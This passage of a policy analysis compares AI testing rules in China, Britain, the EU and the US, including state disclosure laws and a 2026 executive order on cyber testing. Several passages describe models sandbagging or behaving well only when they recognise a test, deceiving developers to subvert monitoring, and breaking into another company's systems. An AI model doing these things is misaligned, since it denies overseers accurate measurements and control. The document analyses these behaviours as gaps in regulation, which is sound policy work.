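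The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies released in September 2025, also covers the misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks and the possibility that humans lose control of it. But the framework is guidance and adds no test that a provider must pass, so China now officially recognizes many more AI risks than it requires providers to test for.

This gap matters more as Chinese models improve. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by mid-2026, independent assessments put the leading Chinese models about three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models. If that holds, a dangerous ability that appears in an American model will probably appear in a Chinese one within a year.

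Of the four sample findings, discriminatory text is the one the Chinese tests are best suited to catch. The provider's main question bank must include at least 450 questions that test for it, although a chatbot can give a few discriminatory answers and still pass.

The tests wouldn't measure whether a model helps a novice past a hard step in making a biological weapon. A question about weapons might appear under terrorism or national security, but reviewers would check the answer for forbidden content and wouldn't have to judge how useful it was. The tests also wouldn't show whether an agent can find and exploit an unknown software flaw, because they don't require anyone to give the model tools and a program to attack.

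Neither text addresses a model that deliberately scores low when it detects a test. In content tests, it is more worrying that a model could deliberately pass by answering cautiously when it recognises test questions, then behave differently with users.

### Britain's permission to test

To find out whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material, a tester has to try to make it produce some. Creating or possessing such images is a crime in the UK even if AI generated them, so a tester whose attack succeeded could be committing an offence. In a letter about planned changes to the law, the Home Office minister wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for this material or faced significant legal risk (Hanson (2025), *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Developers couldn't check when their safeguards failed or whether a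 repair had worked.

The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. It describes this as an increase of more than 26,000%, which implies that the charity found only 13 the year before.

In November 2025 the British government announced that it would let "authorised testers", such as technology companies and child safety charities, check models before release. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said this would "ensure AI systems can be made safe at the source", according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

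The government did this by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. An earlier version would have allowed tests only to investigate image generators made for child abuse, according to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament. The amendment let ministers create a defence for authorised people who commit certain offences while testing. It also covered extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming a child.

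The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations, which need Parliament's approval (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025), but it doesn't itself authorise anyone to test. Testers can't rely on the new defence until regulations are in force and they have authorisation. In July 2026 another law firm, DWF, wrote that the Act was not fully in force and that some parts depended on further regulations (*Crime and Policing Act*).

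The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator for producing child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. An August 2026 copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marked this offence as not yet in force. The offence is aimed at offenders who train ordinary models on abuse images, and the factsheet states that it won't criminalise AI developers.

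Even so, the offence could affect how thoroughly people test. NIST and the EU Code recommend fine-tuning a model to find out what it can do without its safeguards. A tester who fine-tuned an image model to produce abuse images might be adapting it in the way the offence describes. According to the factsheet, the testing defence can allow organisations to possess such generators, for example to study their capabilities. The regulations will need to make equally clear whether testers may create them.

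The larger limitation is that the law permits testing but doesn't require it. One response to the announcement called for "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision", according to Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. This is reasonable, since the companies least interested in safety are the least likely to apply for authorisation. But it would have made little sense to require a test that might have been a crime, so the government had to remove that legal risk first.

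The British law covers none of the four sample findings, because they all fall outside the sexual offences it deals with. But it does address the legal risk to testers when producing harmful output is a crime, which the other texts largely ignore. Neither the US order nor the EU Code gives testers a defence in that situation.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The maximum fine for failing to test a model with systemic risk is less than half that.

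The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the Act, explain that a provider can break it in two ways:

- by selling or launching a system intended to produce the banned material
- by selling or launching a general system that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce it, without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards

A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. For adults, the ban covers realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people, but not cartoons, or images that the person has explicitly agreed to.

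The ban forbids an outcome but does not require testing. The recitals give a long list of possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to complaints, but testing is not among them.

In practice, the provider of a general image generator would find it hard to comply without testing. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". Such attempts probably include jailbreaks but not retraining the model. A provider that has never attacked its own filters will have little evidence that they work and won't know whether its system can be made to produce the material repeatedly.

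The EU's approach lets providers choose any method that works, which gives them more freedom than China's but less certainty. A Chinese provider knows that 100 bad answers in 1,000 is a pass, while an EU provider has to judge what "sufficiently" means and may find out it was wrong only when it is investigated. But the EU rule applies to real use, so a good score on familiar questions wouldn't protect a provider whose system is easy to misuse.

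Testers in the EU face the same legal problem as those in Britain. Under the AI Act's recitals, the ban on child abuse material shouldn't prevent red-teaming to check whether a system complies, if national law has a defence for people who act with legal authority. The recitals don't create a defence in countries that lack one, so a company might be able to run a test lawfully in one member state but commit a crime by running it in another. Testing for intimate images of adults is easier because a company can use pictures of adults who have agreed to it.

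The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final version could settle whether a provider with no test results can still claim its safeguards are adequate.

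## US testing rules after the 2023 order was revoked

The US rules that followed the revocation of the 2023 order barely address what a system produces, unlike China's chatbot rules, Britain's testing defence and the EU's nudification ban. California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require the largest developers to publish how they assess the risk of a catastrophe, but let them choose which tests to run. In June 2026 a new executive order asked developers to let the federal government test their models for hacking ability before release. These tests are voluntary, and the government has kept their details secret.

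### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have regulated the largest models to prevent catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53 follows their recommendations. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

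*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the 2023 order. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains such a model must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and the languages it supports, but doesn't have to publish anything about its tests.

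A large developer has four duties that bear on testing:

- It must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses models against them, applies protections and uses outside assessors.
- By the time it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
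- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
- It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

Breaking these rules can cost up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

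### Does SB 53 require tests?

The law does not mention red-teaming or require developers to run any particular test. A company's framework must describe how it "approaches" assessing whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. One company might assess this through months of attacks by specialists, and another with a few automated benchmarks.

The law has force because it requires companies to comply with their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework that biologists will spend two weeks trying to get each new model to help with a weapon, and then skips this to meet a launch date, it has broken the law. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had called for companies to publish similar frameworks, but no one could penalise a company for ignoring its own.

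This also rewards vagueness, because a company that makes few specific promises is less likely to break one. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law gives no official the power to reject the change. A developer whose model is about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, much as it could under the Seoul commitments.

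SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that published a reassuring test score while knowing that its testers had made little effort could violate this rule, even if its framework didn't commit it to more thorough testing.

The law also avoids the EU's dispute over unreleased models by requiring the framework to cover risks from internal use, including a model getting round the company's oversight. But the regular summaries cover only "any assessment" of those risks, so a company that did no assessments would have nothing to summarise. The 2023 order's reporting clause had the same weakness.

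### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
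- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude discrimination almost completely. A biased model that thousands of employers use might harm far more than 50 people, but through thousands of separate decisions, few of which would cause serious injury.

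The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This is reasonable, since a model that recites a textbook adds little danger. The exclusion is harder to apply to the help that worries biologists most. A model that troubleshoots a novice's failed experiment may use only published facts, but no published source combines them to address that person's problem. A developer could argue either way about whether the exclusion covers such help. If a model saved someone hours of research, as GPT-4 sometimes did in OpenAI's tests, the developer might say it only delivered public information faster.

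The cyberattack clause has a different gap. It covers an agent that attacks a hospital network without supervision, but it may not apply if a criminal directs the same agent step by step, because that is arguably "meaningful human oversight". The harm to the hospital is the same in both cases. The EU Code has no oversight condition for cyber offence.

Developers must report critical safety incidents, and most kinds involve harm that has already happened. These are catastrophic harm, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed. So if a model breaks into another company, as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer would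 have to report it only if someone were hurt, the damage were catastrophic or the model had used this kind of deception.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature had passed its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she proposed replacing it with nearly the exact text of SB 53. Legislators then negotiated some stricter measures back in. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed rewrite in 2026.

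The rewritten law, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are the same as California's. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. They must also register their ownership and contact details, but not test results, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

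The most important addition may be the new office's power to write rules, although this places no new demands on developers yet. The office may consider requiring companies to report or publish more information if this would help safety and transparency. For example, it could ask how long testers had or whether they could fine-tune the model, details that a company can leave out of its summary under SB 53.

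Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until a year later. In 2027, Illinois will therefore require summaries of assessments made under a framework it doesn't yet require, though a company that complies with California's law will already have one.

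| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

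### What an Illinois auditor checks

The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

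This is a compliance audit, and the auditor doesn't have to attack the model. If a framework promises two weeks of testing by biologists and the company gave them three days, the auditor should report a deviation. But if the framework promised only three days, the company has complied, even if that was far too short. The EU Code's external evaluators have a more useful role here because they test the model themselves.

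Still, the Illinois audit fixes a weakness in the Californian and New York laws, under which outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that it followed its framework. Wang and colleagues could score companies on the White House commitments using only what the companies chose to publish. An Illinois auditor will see unpublished records, and a company that refuses to hire one can be fined. A developer can comply with a federal standard instead of the Illinois law only if that standard requires equivalent audits.

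### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

While states were writing disclosure laws, the federal government kept its AI testing institute but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security".

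CAISI kept much of the institute's work under the new name. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute's joint tests with Britain in 2024 had also covered biology and hacking and left out bias. The attention to foreign competition was new. Lutnick told CAISI to compare American models with those of adversaries, to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology abroad.

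"Demonstrable" could narrow the work in practice, much as NIST's insistence on existing evidence had narrowed its Generative AI Profile.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that had agreed to testing. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes what the agreements cover:

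- tests before a model is public, and further assessment afterwards
- research on AI capabilities and security
- testing in classified environments
- participation by evaluators from other parts of government

CAISI reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which made testers less likely to mistake a refusal for an inability to answer.

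Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation first. The emphasis did change, but government testing had never stopped, and 40 evaluations could not have been completed in a few weeks. The total is evidence that testing took place, but the announcement doesn't list the models or give any results, so outsiders can tell little about how thorough the tests were or what companies did in response.

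### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the intelligence and security agencies a larger role in testing. An earlier draft, from May, was not adopted. It would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners could have it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order set the period at 30.

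The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells several agencies to build a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also has them design a voluntary framework with developers. Together these would work roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
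2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government systems, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision depends on whether the model reaches a threshold of cyber capability.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

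The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the general public may wait longer. The order doesn't specify how long partners should have access before the public does, or what should happen if the government finds something alarming.

The rest of the order helps explain this design. It creates a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute repairs, and it asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. A model that can find unknown flaws is dangerous if criminals use it, but it is also the best tool for finding those flaws first, and early access gives defenders time to do so. The testing therefore helps decide who gets a model first, whereas under the EU Code a company tests to decide whether it can release the model.

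The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Both the May draft and the final text ruled out that kind of mandatory approval.

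### A finished framework that nobody can read

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August an official told CBS News that it was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, Axios reported (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). After the meeting, Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

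Outsiders know about the framework mainly from leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework reportedly doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

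The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can change or withdraw a closed model after finding a problem, but nobody can recall an open one, and users can remove its safeguards. Early testing, if it is useful at all, should therefore be most useful for open models. The exclusion makes more sense as a way to avoid discouraging American companies from publishing open models, but that is mainly a commercial reason.

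A better argument for secrecy is that published test questions could end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, and that a detailed list of the NSA's concerns would help attackers. This justifies hiding the questions, but not the procedure, the rights of the companies involved, or the consequences of a bad result. NIST's voluntary guidance and even the EU Code's rules on weapons testing are public without including instructions that attackers could use.

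The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear by then which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether a participating company could also share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters for testing elsewhere because the UK AI Security Institute and some of the external evaluators that the EU Code requires depend on early access to American models.

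### A return to testing or a retreat to hacking?

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of the most capable models. This overlooks CAISI, which had tested unreleased models before the order. But the president had not previously asked for such tests himself, and he had revoked the 2023 order that made companies report theirs.

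NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes a stronger case that testing is returning. It argues that a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities is "a sturdier foundation for model review" than Biden's order, and that a workable compulsory system would need one. The argument has some merit. The 2023 order used computing power to decide which models to cover, then asked companies for the results of their own tests. The NSA is supposed to measure dangerous capabilities directly, using questions the companies haven't seen.

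However, the benchmark covers little. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the 2026 tests as "cybersecurity assessments" that measure offensive capability. The 2023 order's interim list also included biological weapons, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, towards security against threats like cyberattacks. It adds that there could be gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find a problem.

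The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert could notice. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and government contracts and don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage as well as a security measure.

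That proposal would bring in a second opinion without publishing the test, which seems better than the present arrangement, but it would not widen the test. The order's text plainly narrows the testing to hacking, so even an excellent benchmark could miss every other danger. Federal testing as a whole is broader, because CAISI's mandate still includes biological and chemical weapons. But the order names NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as one of the agencies that the leading agencies should consult, and a company that gives the NSA access to its model for a month has no duty to give CAISI's biologists the same access.

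### The argument over de facto licensing

Events in June made some observers doubt that the "voluntary" arrangements were voluntary in practice. Within weeks of the order, the administration made Anthropic suspend access to its new model, Fable 5, which had advanced cyber capabilities. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations. OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), and said it didn't think this should become "the long-term default".

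The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that both cases proved the order had created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion in August, after the administration had finished the framework. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

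The argument is that a developer who has watched the government shut down a competitor's flagship product will think hard before declining a request for 30 days' access. If it expects trouble for releasing a model without the government's approval, it needs permission in practice, even though the law doesn't require it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that developers now know the government can suspend their products with little warning, "under criteria the public has never seen".

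Those who accept that the order's testing is voluntary cite the limits of its legal authority. According to an analysis in Just Security, the order invokes no statute that could support compulsory licensing, so courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it. Biden's order, by contrast, cited the Defense Production Act for its reporting requirement. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reports that taking part gives the government no authority to delay or prevent a model's release.

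This is right about the order, but it doesn't resolve the complaint. Courts can strike down a requirement only if somebody challenges it, and a company that agrees to a request under pressure has little to challenge. The government can also intervene without the order. The Congressional Research Service lists the Anthropic suspension separately, among the administration's "other approaches". A promise that this order creates no licence therefore doesn't protect a developer from whatever powers the administration used against Fable 5.

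This still differs from licensing. Both interventions came before the framework was finished, so they are weak evidence of how it works. They show that the government was willing to act against particular models, which it might have done without any order. A real licensing system would usually have published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Developers seem to have some of the burden of a licence and few of these protections, and the public can't check whether a model that went through the process is any safer.

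Only Congress could settle the matter for good, as the Atlantic Council argues, since the next president can revoke this order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. In early July 2026 the Congressional Research Service pointed to two proposals:

- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before release. Its title suggests that it is concerned with discrimination, which the other US measures leave out.
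- A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing of the most capable models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, names Representatives Obernolte and Trahan as its bipartisan sponsors.

A June bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST by statute, which would give federal testers a firmer basis than a secretary's announcement.

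A bipartisan discussion draft from the same week as the order would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring anything similar, the US would lose its only binding requirements for developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks.

### The four sample findings

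| Finding | State laws | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes discriminatory text | Not covered | Not covered |
| A model helps a novice past a hard step towards a biological weapon | A large developer must publish how it assesses this risk and summarise the results, but chooses its own tests | Not covered, though CAISI can test for it |
| An agent finds and exploits an unknown software flaw | As above, if the agent could cause a catastrophe without meaningful human oversight | Covered, if the developer takes part |
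| A model scores low on purpose when it notices a test | No test required, but possibly a reportable incident | No known check |

For biological weapons, the state laws are more useful than the order. They require a developer to consider whether its model could give expert-level help with such weapons. If the developer's assessment found that the model helped a novice get past a hard step, omitting this from the published summary could be misleading, though the developer could redact the details for public safety. But no state law would stop it from releasing the model unless its own framework did.

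The order is best suited to catching models that can find and exploit software flaws. An offensive cyber benchmark should measure that ability, and government specialists would have up to a month to examine a model that did well. They would never see the model if its developer didn't volunteer or planned to release it as an open model.

Under the state laws, a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers who test whether a model will sandbag, or deliberately score low, therefore needn't report it if it does. If a model sandbags on an ordinary test of weapons capabilities and the developer finds out later, the developer may have to report it, provided that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception is sensible because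 a duty to report every such finding would discourage researchers from testing for sandbagging, though nothing requires them to test for it.

Under the federal order, a deliberately low test score could do more damage than a misleading line in a report. The NSA director decides which models are covered based on their measured ability, so a model that underperformed on hacking tests on purpose might never be covered. The government would then have no right to its 30 days, and hospitals and banks would get no head start on fixing the flaws the model could find.
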